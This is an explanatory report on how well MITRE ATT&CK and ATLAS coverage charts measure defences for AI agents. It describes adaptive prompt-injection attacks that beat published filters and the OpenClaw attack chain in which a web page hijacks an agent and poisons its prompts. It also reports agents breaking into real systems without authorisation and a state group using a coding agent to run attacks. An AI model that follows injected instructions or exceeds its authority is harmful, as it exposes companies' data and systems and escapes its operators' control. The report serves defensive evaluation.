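These studies criticise coverage as a score, but they give much less reason to stop using the charts for planning. Even if a coloured cell proves little, companies can use the blank ones to find techniques worth checking. In the Virkud study, blank cells led the researchers to two techniques that the products apparently could have detected, reading browser information and looking up Group Policy (the settings that administrators apply across a company's Windows computers). Both leave traces in system logs. The vendors may have had good reasons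 to leave these techniques out, but a company could now check whether it needs its own rules for them.

The nslookup example suggests checking similar techniques before treating a blank as a gap, because the company may have a suitable rule under another label. Running the attack is a better check. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* recommends recording detections and priorities in ATT&CK Navigator, then testing the detections repeatedly with libraries such as Atomic Red Team. A security team can use the chart to decide what to test next and to divide the work, without calculating a percentage.

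Governments also organise security guidance around coverage. One example is *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC). Its practical requirements include that organisations should review high-volume network traffic before collecting it, to avoid filling their systems with low-value records, and should have tools that can regularly run both built-in and custom rules.

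A coverage chart can also show an experienced team what it has overlooked. Mitropoulos, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says the problem he sees most often is teams with blind spots they don't know about. He includes teams that map their coverage without a systematic way to decide what counts as covered. A blank cell would help teams that haven't mapped their coverage, but those that have also need a written rule for when to mark a technique as covered.

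Labels can also help an analyst understand an unfamiliar alert, as Crone argues for ATLAS. The risk assessors who disliked coverage as a measure of security still valued ATT&CK for explaining incidents. Virkud and colleagues agree that ATT&CK is useful for explanation, and object mainly to using coverage to measure how well a product detects attacks.

### Which lessons apply to AI systems

The warning about counting labels applies to ATLAS. If one AI security product labels its detection of the brochure attack as indirect prompt injection and another labels it as exfiltration through an agent's tools, their charts will show different techniques even if both raise an alert on the same event. The office assistant's company would learn more by replaying the attack against both products than by comparing their charts.

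The lesson about techniques that nobody can usefully detect also applies to AI attacks. A company could claim to detect indirect prompt injection by writing a rule that flags every document containing an instruction. But brochures, manuals and meeting notes are full of instructions, so the rule would flag many harmless documents, the same problem as with the rule for malware that checks its surroundings.

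Implementation coverage works best for the parts of an AI attack that use tools. Suppose the office assistant can send data out in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared file. The company can list these three routes and test a rule for each. If it has a rule only for email, its implementation coverage is one in three.

The injection step has no comparable list, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways. The company could instead count input channels, such as attachments, web pages and calendar entries, which would reveal any channel nobody had tested. But detecting one brochure is weak evidence that the company would detect a differently worded one. Unlike two ways of creating a scheduled task, which differ in what they do to the computer, two brochures may differ only in wording, yet the model may follow one and ignore the other.

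A single test also shows less when the model's behavior varies. A command that creates a scheduled task usually leaves the same records each time, so one run is often enough to check whether a rule matches it. But the office assistant followed the brochure's instruction in only 14 of 20 attempts. If a red team had tried the brochure once and nothing had happened, the company would not have known whether a control had worked or the model had ignored the instruction by chance.

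Repeated attempts matter less for a fixed rule that checks tool calls, because the rule returns the same result every time the team runs it on the same stored record.

Robustness is harder to score when the detection is itself a model. Virkud and colleagues could compare rules because they could read the conditions in them, and the Center's calculator also needs readable rules. A guardrail that classifies text has no such conditions to read, and its supplier may replace the model behind it. A company has to attack that guardrail to find out how hard it is to evade. The company can still assess the robustness of a rule that checks tool calls by reasoning about it. For example, to steal a credential by email, an attacker must get the assistant to send a message, however the brochure is worded.

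## Does a technique marked as covered stay covered when the attack changes?

Suppose the office assistant's company repairs its filter, and by September the filter stops every brochure from the March test. The company then marks indirect prompt injection as covered. That entry is accurate for those brochures, but the label also applies to any other instruction hidden in anything the assistant reads. An attacker who can choose among five words at each position in a 20-word instruction can write about 95 trillion versions of it without changing the language, layout or pretext.

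A filter that passes a random sample of tests may still fail against an attacker, because attackers don't pick their wording at random. If the filter misses one wording in a million, 200 random test brochures will almost certainly not include it, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time. A random sample is often enough in factory quality control, where checking 200 bolts gives an estimate of how many faulty ones customers will get, because the customers' bolts also come from the batch at random.

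### Fixed, reworded and adaptive tests

A fixed (or static) test runs the same list of attacks against every defence. A reworded test paraphrases or disguises those attacks, as Maiorano did with the phrase filter, but the changes don't depend on how the defence responds. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and uses the result of each attempt to change the next one.

Fixed tests lose their value as models improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed attacks from early studies of agents had stopped working on newly released leading models by mid-2025. Passing such a test today is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

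*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) tested whether guardrails recognised 476 prompt injections before and after the researchers altered them with invisible characters, look-alike characters or automated changes to the text. An altered attack counted as a success if the guardrail classified it as harmless, regardless of how the language model behind it would have responded.

A guardrail's verdict can change even when the attack's wording doesn't. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested openly available guardrails, such as Llama Guard, by adding documents of the kind an assistant retrieves while answering a question. On average, this changed 10.9% of verdicts on users' requests and 8.4% on models' answers, mostly for the worse. Commercial services may behave differently, but the office assistant's filter could likewise give different verdicts on the same request depending on which company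 files the assistant has just opened.

A filter built for one technique may also do little against a related one. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) tested jailbreak guardrails that use language models on 203 prompt injections and rated their ability to filter the injections as "modest at best".

### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

The best-known adaptive test is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the main result for each defence, though rates varied with the model behind it.

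| Approach | Defences | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for each |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
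| A check that relies on hidden information | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

Meta SecAlign, for example, had reported that 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents, succeeded. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Data Sentinel's figure in the table measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

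The attackers had generous access. In the search method, a language model proposed attacks and revised them using the results, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Against filters, it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. A second method trained an attacking model by trial and error, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample, and gave it the methods section of the defence's paper. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

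They ran the search method and AgentDojo's fixed attack on the same 80 scenarios, so the two can be compared directly.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
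| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON each stopped every fixed attack, so a company using either one could have marked prompt injection as covered. But the adaptive attack succeeded in most scenarios.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, with or without a defence. A company that tested only its finished product would probably have credited the filter it had bought, even though the model did just as well without one. But the adaptive attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

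Model Armor, a commercial service from Google, barely changed the fixed attack's success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lowered the adaptive attack's rate from 100% to 90%. It helped more with GPT-5 Mini. Model Armor also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed, from 74% to 59%. PIGuard, the hardest filter to beat with Gemini, reduced it to 39%.

Human competitors together beat all 29 scenarios that both they and the search method attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the competitors because many people could try each scenario, but the best single participant who attempted all 29 also did slightly better than the search, at 75%.

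A newer guardrail appears to be a counter-example, although the attack used to test it adapted to only one of its components. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that compares prompts with a library of known jailbreaks and also analyses them with other tools. Its developers used a language model to swap synonyms repeatedly until prompts looked less like those in the library. More prompts got past the library, but the system's overall detection rate improved. An attacker who revised each prompt according to the whole system's verdict would be a harder test.

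### What public competitions found

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes 44 scenarios in which agents, such as a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records, had simulated tools and rules to follow. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts caused a policy violation, and participants broke every model on every target behaviour.

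The violations included leaking confidential information, producing prohibited content, taking prohibited actions, and adopting goals that conflicted with the agent's rules. The overall success rate was 12.7% per user session, or about 3.4% per attempt. Attacks that sought prohibited actions succeeded in 4.2% of sessions when typed into the chat and 36.8% when hidden in outside data. A company that tested its agent only through the chat window could therefore get a misleadingly low figure for prompt injection.

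Attacks that succeeded on one model often worked on others, especially if the first model was one of the more robust ones. One template, with only the harmful task changed, caused violations in 45% to 58% of behaviours on three Gemini models of the time. Attackers can therefore develop an attack on one product and use it on another they have never tried.

A later competition on Gray Swan's platform tested only indirect injection and required attackers to hide what had happened from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other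 models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks they took from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks that beat weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

### Stronger models as attackers

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competitions. To see whether the problem was nearly solved, they built an attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts. The attacker could make up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

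| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have earned a perfect score for indirect prompt injection if tested only against the weaker attacker, but it failed in a third of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself and could make more queries.

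These figures measure whether a model follows outside instructions at all, not real damage. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading while the user booked a tutor. A model that follows those instructions might still refuse to steal a password. The researchers had also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, their attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. That test had different goals, a different attacker and only 25 queries per scenario, so the lower rate can't be credited to the defences alone.

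### Ordinary attackers, higher costs and extra layers

One objection to adaptive tests is that few real attackers have such access. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, partly because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. An attacker who emails a brochure to the office assistant's company can't see how the assistant reacted or what confidence score the filter gave.

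This is a good reason not to treat adaptive success rates as forecasts of how often a company will be breached. It is a weaker reason to ignore them, because the attacker may be able to buy the same assistant and practise on it, or reuse an attack that worked on another model. The successful searches also didn't need a huge number of queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of them took no more than 13 to 46, depending on the defence.

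A defence can also be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder without stopping them. Nasr and colleagues themselves say filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) points out that the attacker has to deceive the filter as well as the model. But the added effort may be small. Model Armor raised the median number of queries from 13 to 22, which matters little to an automated attacker. The extra attempts help the defender most when each failure raises an alert, but an attacker who practises on a private copy won't trigger any.

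Adding layers helps less when they resemble each other. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters even when the filters were combined, possibly because filters trained on similar examples miss similar attacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes redundant checks for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Two kinds of attack still succeeded, and it was hard to make the checks distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones without making the agent less useful. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend several layers. The office assistant's company would probably gain more by pairing its filter with a limit on outgoing messages than by buying a second filter.

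### Limits that don't depend on wording

Unlike a filter, such a limit checks what the assistant is about to do, regardless of how the brochure's text influenced it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that careful design could keep a system secure even if its model remains vulnerable.

CaMeL and Progent are two research systems built on this idea. CaMeL plans the agent's actions before outside content can influence them, and tracks where each piece of data came from. Progent writes a set of permissions from the user's request and checks every tool call against them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results. Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL blocked every injection of the kind it was designed to stop, and completed 77% of tasks, compared with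 84% for an undefended agent.

These were mostly fixed tests, the kind that had made the 12 earlier defences look strong. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because its planning would have made the attack fail in most of their scenarios. That reason supports the design, but CaMeL wasn't tested against their adaptive attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent. They targeted the part that is easiest to mislead, a language model that can widen permissions during a task, and disguised the malicious action as a routine step that was already authorised. They averaged the results over three runs.

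| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up against the disguised attack, but the attack was weak. It used a single handwritten template, and the disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which ignored the injections in one of the three applications even without a defence. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

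Strict limits can stop useful work as well as attacks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences on tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. CaMeL scored zero on every measure with all four models, so no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no ordinary tasks either.

The protection also depends on how developers build the limit. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to a coding agent that writes free-form commands instead of calling a fixed set of tools, and neither adaptation measurably improved security. The paper claims this only for its own adaptations, but free-form commands are plausibly harder to limit because one command can do many things.

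Even a well-built limit leaves some attacks open. If the office assistant may write only to approved addresses, a brochure can't make it email a credential to a stranger, but it could still make the assistant give the employee a false summary. Narisetty and colleagues also point to tasks where outside content has to trigger an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because someone requested it by email. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action, but people get tired of checking.

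### What a "covered" entry has to state

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that studies of prompt injection defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. A "covered" entry in a company's chart has the same problem unless it states the conditions of the test. At least five of them can change the result:

- **Attacker access:** MELON let through 76% of attacks on one model when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% when the attacker did. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a copy of itself in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden, and in 61% when the attacker could read it.
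- **Number of attempts:** In a follow-up to the 2025 competition, Zou and colleagues tried selected attacks on 19 models. One attempt per behaviour caused violations in 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%.
- **Test date:** The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. A test from before those rounds won't include the attacks that participants discovered in them.
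- **Model version:** When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.
- **Configuration:** Narisetty and colleagues let Progent update its permissions during a task. The researchers behind *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) switched those updates off, so "protected by Progent" could describe either set-up. Their record gives this setting and the exact version of the model that wrote the permissions. For several other defences, it also identifies the version of the code.

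For the office assistant, an invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique and scope | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), by email only; calendar invitations and shared files untested |
| Result | Control blocked every message to an unapproved address; alerts not tested |
| Attacker access | Could email employees, knew the rule, and practised on a copy of the assistant with full logs |
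| Attempts | 300, each revised after the last; no credential left the company |
| Test date | 21 September 2026 |
| Model version | Supplier's exact version number and reasoning setting |
| Configuration | List of approved addresses, filter settings, file permissions and software versions on the test date |

The testers based each attempt on the results of the last, so the attempts weren't independent. The company therefore can't use the formula for independent attempts to calculate a maximum success rate from the 300 failures, but it can still report how hard the testers tried.

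The entry also helps the company decide when to test again. If the supplier replaces the model, results for the injection step no longer apply, because the new model may follow instructions in brochures that the old one ignored. The rule on outgoing messages doesn't depend on the model, so a short check that it still runs may be enough. But if someone adds a whole domain to the approved addresses, the company should retest the rule even if nothing else has changed.

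## What attacks and failures are missing from the lists?

A company could test its office assistant against every technique in ATLAS and still not know whether the assistant would resist an attack that ATLAS doesn't include. Attackers can use a method before MITRE describes it. Full coverage of the list in September 2025 was therefore no evidence of protection against the dozens of techniques MITRE has added since.

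### How an attack gets onto a list

MITRE adds an entry for an attack only after someone discovers the attack and shares enough evidence to describe it. The evidence for the 14 agent entries of autumn 2025 came from research that Zenity had presented at security conferences and from other published work. Other entries begin with an incident. Zenity says the ATLAS technique AI Service API was inspired by SesameOp, malware that received its commands through an AI company's service.

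ATLAS depends on what researchers choose to study and what their employers let them publish. Zenity, for example, had a commercial reason to look for attacks on agents. If a bank finds a new attack on its own assistant and keeps it private, that finding won't be added to ATLAS. MITRE does invite anyone to submit case studies, and it runs a database for reporting AI incidents. Cunningham and Dotter also describe a rapid-response process for analysing major incidents as they occur.

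### From the OpenClaw attacks to new entries

Between 25 January and 3 February 2026, security researchers reported four attacks on the open-source agent OpenClaw, which can act across a user's systems. MITRE published its analysis on 9 February.

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. The researcher could type requests into the chat window to read credentials from the agent's configuration file and take over its container, the isolated environment in which it runs. In the second, researchers hid malicious instructions in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a public registry. They also exploited software flaws to make the skill look trustworthy, and users downloaded it more than 4,000 times within an hour. In the third, a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker change the agent's settings, turn off the step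 in which the user confirms an action, and run commands on the computer outside the container.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, demonstrated the fourth attack with a malicious web page. An analyst could label its steps as follows.

| Step | ATLAS entry that fits |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a hidden instruction in the web page | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| The instruction imitates the agent's own control markers, and the agent runs a powerful tool without approval | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
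| A script adds malicious instructions to the agent's future system prompts | AI Agent Context Poisoning or Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| The agent takes further commands from the attacker's server | AI Agent (AML.T0108) |

The last entry, MITRE's *AI Agent*, describes nearly the whole attack. In it, an attacker uses prompt injection to turn a victim's agent into a channel for commands, then keeps control by changing the agent's configuration or poisoning its context.

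MITRE reports that the investigation found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", though its table doesn't mark which seven. It also says that all the techniques had worked or appeared in real attacks elsewhere. Both statements could be true if some of the techniques existed before ATLAS listed them, which would mean that companies were exposed to techniques they couldn't yet look up.

A technique can also be listed before a defence against it is known. For three techniques in the table, including changing an agent's configuration, MITRE lists the mitigations as still under investigation. Changing the configuration also undermines controls a company may already count as working. If a hidden instruction could change the office assistant's settings, it might switch off approval for outside messages. The company should therefore test who can change a control as well as whether the control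 works.

MITRE suggests using the most frequent techniques, including prompt injection and tool invocation, to decide what to fix first. That is sensible for a quick response, but the frequencies come from four demonstrations over ten days. They may reflect what interested the researchers more than what attackers usually do.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Splitting an attack into techniques can also leave out how the attacker combined them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders had used Claude models to help with attacks, so the study concerns AI as the attacker's tool. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, recording 13,873 observations across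 all 14 tactics.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a weak indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives averages of about 16 techniques for the least skilled attackers and about 20 for the most skilled. The gap is probably small because a model can supply technical knowledge that an attacker lacks.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. It measures how concerning the misuse was, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

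| Attribute | Relationship with the risk score |
|---|---|
| Number of techniques | Correlation of 0.27 |
| Technical skill | Correlation of 0.28, after removing skill from the score |
| Chat window, programming interface or coding agent | No statistically detectable difference |
| Use of AI for lateral movement (spreading through a network) | 10.5 points higher on average |

The number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores (a correlation of 0.27). Which techniques an account used was more informative. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

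The highest-scoring attacker was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored group whose spying campaign it disrupted in 2025. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many techniques, and several low-risk attackers used more. But GTG-1002 had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a set of hacking tools so that the agent could carry out most of an attack itself. It ran commands, stole credentials and decided what to do next, with people stepping in at a few key points.

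### What ATT&CK leaves out about autonomy

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has no identifiers for the behaviour that made GTG-1002 dangerous: running an attack from one stage to the next, changing course based on what it finds, and acting without human involvement. They propose new categories that span the existing techniques, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

One could reply that a list of techniques is the wrong place for this information. A remote login leaves much the same record whether a person or a model chose to make it, so a rule that detects the login may not need another label. A new identifier would also do little to fix the count, since it would only raise GTG-1002's total from 30 techniques to 31. Investigators would learn more from the order of the steps, the time between them and the points where a person intervened. Attack Flow, a project of the Center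 for Threat-Informed Defense, lets them record incident evidence as connected steps.

The criticism may also be partly out of date. Anthropic published it in June 2026, and in October MITRE added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to ATT&CK, along with a campaign describing an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention orchestration, so Anthropic's claim is worth checking against the new entries before repeating it.

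ATLAS already covers some autonomous behaviour. MITRE's *Deploy AI Agent* (AML.T0103) describes an attacker who launches an agent, gives it a goal and tools, and may disable user interactions so that nobody blocks its actions. The agent may then decide for itself how to reach the goal. This is close to what GTG-1002 did, although the entry refers to agents with access to systems in the victim's environment.

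The study's sample also limits how far its results apply. It includes only Claude accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to label. Work that an attacker did by hand or with another company's model wouldn't appear. Few accounts were involved in lateral movement, possibly because most attackers did that part without Claude. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

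The risk score includes the model's contribution, so someone who hands most of an attack to Claude will tend to score higher. GTG-1002 compromised government targets in several countries, which is stronger evidence of danger than the score.

### Failures without an outside attacker

ATLAS lists attacker actions, so it leaves out an assistant's own mistakes, and new releases are unlikely to change that. For example, MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101) covers an attacker who uses an agent's tools to destroy files. If an employee asks the office assistant to tidy a shared folder and it deletes the only copy of a contract, the entry doesn't apply because there is no attacker, even though the tool call and the damage could be the same.

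An analyst who used the label anyway would make attacks look more common than they are. The choice of label also affects detection. A rule that requires a hidden instruction followed by an unexpected tool call would miss the deletion, which involved no hidden instruction.

A model can also exceed its authority while pursuing a legitimate task. According to the testing organisation METR, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. Later that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. ATT&CK techniques could describe many of the actions in such an incident, but they wouldn't explain why a model did something its operator hadn't authorised.

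AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* is an attempt to list this kind of failure. Its premise is that an agent that is neither compromised nor malicious can still be a threat because nobody adequately controls its capabilities. AEGIS publishes *ATX-1* itself, so the list doesn't have the standing of MITRE's or NIST's. OWASP's list for agents already has an entry for rogue agents (ASI10), and Microsoft's taxonomy covers related failures.

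Ordinary use can cause harm even when the assistant stays within its permissions. If it gives an employee the wrong deadline for cancelling a contract, the company may pay for another year. OWASP's misinformation entry covers this case, but an ATLAS chart would have no place for it. A team that reports only by ATLAS technique may leave such findings out, so the company needs to record them elsewhere.

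### Agents that affect one another

The lists partly cover interactions between agents, but a chart of separate techniques can miss problems that arise from those interactions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions and interact by communicating directly or by changing a shared environment. The agents often communicate in ordinary language instead of a fixed format, which makes it harder to check what they may ask of each other.

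Suppose the office assistant can read confidential files but can't send messages outside the company, while a purchasing agent can email suppliers but can't open those files. The office assistant puts a summary of a confidential budget in a shared folder, and the purchasing agent attaches it to an email to a supplier. Each agent has followed its permissions, and testing them separately could have found nothing wrong. The company would have to test them together and track where the information came from.

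If an attacker had started this with a hidden instruction, an analyst could use ATLAS labels for the injection and the final email. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) argues that shared memory, delegated tools and communication between agents create different kinds of vulnerabilities from those in single systems. ATLAS has entries for several of the elements involved, including poisoned memory and misused tools. OWASP covers interactions between agents more directly, with entries for insecure communication (ASI07) and failures that spread from one agent to another (ASI08).

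### Testing without a list

In list-driven testing, the red team chooses a technique and tries it on the system. In open-ended testing, it chooses an outcome the company wants to prevent, such as a confidential file leaving the company, and looks for any way to cause it.

Tests that follow a list are easier to repeat, which makes it easier to compare results from March and September, and they keep testers from skipping dull techniques. But a test plan copied from ATLAS in early January 2026 couldn't have included the seven techniques from the OpenClaw investigation. Open-ended tests can find such attacks, though their results depend heavily on the testers' skill and are harder to compare. If a team finds nothing new, the system may be secure, or the testers may have run out of ideas.

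A company can therefore use the list for regular checks and reserve some time for testers to work without it. If they find something new and can reproduce it, the company can add it to the regular checks without waiting for MITRE to list it.

### When a finding fits no label

A company can look for signs that its list is incomplete by measuring the share of open-ended findings that fit no label. Suppose the office assistant's September test produces 40 findings from list-driven testing and 20 from open-ended testing. All 40 list-driven findings have labels because each of those tests started from one. Three of the 20 open-ended findings fit no ATLAS entry, a rate of 15%. Combining the two groups would lower the rate to 5%, and running more list-driven tests would lower the combined rate further.

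The company still has to find out why the three findings didn't fit:

- ATLAS lists the first attack under a name the analyst didn't know, so the finding needs a label.
- The second is the deleted contract, which belongs in a list of failure modes because there was no attacker.
- The third is an attack that relies on two agents passing information between them, and no entry describes the part that made it work. After checking the latest release, the company could propose an entry to MITRE.

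Only the third suggests that ATLAS is incomplete. With one such finding in 20, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%, so the company shouldn't read much into a small change between tests. It should also use the same ATLAS version for both tests.

A rate of zero unmatched findings is only weak evidence that a list is complete. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 of their observations to ATT&CK and still concluded that it lacked the most important behaviour, orchestration. Their method may have contributed to the full match, since they extracted techniques from each summary before matching them, and orchestration is a way of combining techniques. Tools that attach a label before the test runs will also report few or no unlabelled findings, regardless of what the test finds. Analysts need to be able to choose "no suitable entry" and to note anything important that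 the chosen labels leave out.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they missed in a survey. If many of the species they saw appeared only once, there are probably others they haven't seen. The Good–Turing estimate uses this idea:

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of findings and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. Suppose the 20 open-ended findings fall into 11 kinds, six of which appeared once and three twice. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 6/20, or 30%. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen kinds as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. For this test, the estimated minimum is 36/6, or six.

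These figures measure something different from the rate of unlabelled findings. ATLAS may already include a kind of attack that the testers haven't seen, and it may have no entry for one they found ten times.

Software researchers have applied such estimates to fuzzing, which tests programs with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It is unclear whether anyone has published one for AI red teaming, where the assumptions fit less well. The basic method assumes that findings are independent draws from an unchanging population, but red-teamers repeat what works, share ideas and change direction when they lose interest. The result also depends on how finely analysts divide the findings. If they treat every differently worded brochure as a new kind, all 20 findings will be unique and the estimated chance that the next finding will be a new kind will be 100%.
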